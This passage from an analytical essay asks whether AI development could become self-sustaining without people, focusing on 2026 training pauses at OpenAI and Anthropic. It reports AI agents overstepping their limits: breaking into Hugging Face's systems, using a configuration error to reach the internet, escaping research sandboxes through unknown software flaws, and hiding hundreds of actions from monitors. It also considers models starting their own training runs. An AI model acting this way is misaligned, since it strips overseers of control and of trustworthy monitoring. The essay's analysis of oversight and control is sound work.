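| Human text | Four |
| Code executor | Five |
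| Human text and code executor | None |

The loop can now keep getting training data from either human text or the code executor, so it needs only one of them. It has no substitute for computing power or aims.

The third row makes the loop look more independent than it is, because Absolute Zero started from a model that had already learned from human text. For now, the second route can replace fresh text in later rounds but not the text the first model was trained on.

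We could also list permission to train as an input. Training doesn't use it up, but at a company that controls its computers, a training run can't start without it. By the rule we applied to training data, permission is therefore a reactant, and removing it from the food set leaves no RAF set.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld this permission in 2026. OpenAI did so first, after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned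 run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

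The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside AI safety organisation, also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. UA.News'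 *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

These pauses are good evidence that people still controlled both the permission to train and the computing power. They also show a limit of the RAF test. The test would delete every reaction if permission disappeared, but the existing models kept working. OpenAI's agents tested its defences, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research that UA.News expects to make up for part of the delay. A pause in training prevents the next model from being made, but the loop can still produce code and ideas for use when training resumes.

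Permission is also less secure than a physical input, because chips can run without it. If a model could start its own training run, withholding permission would not stop it, and people would have to cut off its computing power. The September incident was a small step in that direction, because a model got past a control people had set. But limited internet access is far from control of enough chips to train a frontier model.

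Keeping control also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

Anthropic now also requires a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to help create later models. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If a development cycle takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens it by about 8%, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. A longer cycle slows any compounding but doesn't reduce how much each gain contributes to the next.

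One company's pause has less effect on the industry. If other developers can make similar models, the network still has another route when one developer withdraws permission, just as it does when the code executor is removed but human text is still available. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in the lead. A more effective pause would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

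In its June essay, Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to a sentence quoted in Scientific American. Fortune (2026) described the essay more strongly, as a call for an industry-wide pause. In November, Amodei went beyond asking for the option and called for the industry to slow down. But according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

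Governments can withdraw permission too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

### Will people always have to set the direction?

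Anthropic describes three possible futures:

1. **Progress stalls.** Bigger models stop bringing better judgement, or chips and electricity run short. Existing AI still spreads through the economy.
2. **Gains compound with people in charge.** AI does most of the development work, while people choose the research directions and judge the results.
3. **AI systems build their own successors.** The pace depends on computing, and people mostly oversee and verify the work.

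Anthropic considers the first unlikely, thinks the evidence points towards the second, and calls the third plausible if current trends continue. In November, Amodei still maintained that models could not create their successors without people, though he thought they might be able to soon.

The second future has improvement without closure, and the third has both. The list leaves out closure without improvement, in which AI systems can replace themselves indefinitely but no longer improve. This is a real possibility, because in experiments, loops that rely on their own judgement usually stop improving after a few rounds.

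The difference between the second and third futures depends largely on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose problems that matter, know which results to trust and recognise a dead end. One view is that humans will continue to provide taste for a long time. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing may not produce it, and that a new kind of model might be necessary. Its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important.

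The opposing view is that taste is another skill that models lack at first and then learn. Anthropic compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once did badly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a person can judge an explanation of a joke in seconds, so good and bad examples are easy to collect. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced.

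However, a model may not need taste as good as a person's. Suppose that one in five of a researcher's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of a model's. The model can find just as many good ideas by testing four times as many. That is reasonable when each test is a short run on a small model, but very expensive when an idea can only be tested in a full-scale training run. It is therefore likely that direction-setting will be automated first in research where experiments are small, and that people will keep making decisions about the largest runs for longer.

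People may also choose to keep making those decisions after models can make them well. AERA's designers chose to keep its motivations fixed, even though the system could rewrite other parts of itself. A company could similarly require a person to approve the aims of every large training run. Because of that policy, its pipeline would fail the RAF test when people are excluded, however capable its models were. A competitor without such a policy could still close its own loop.
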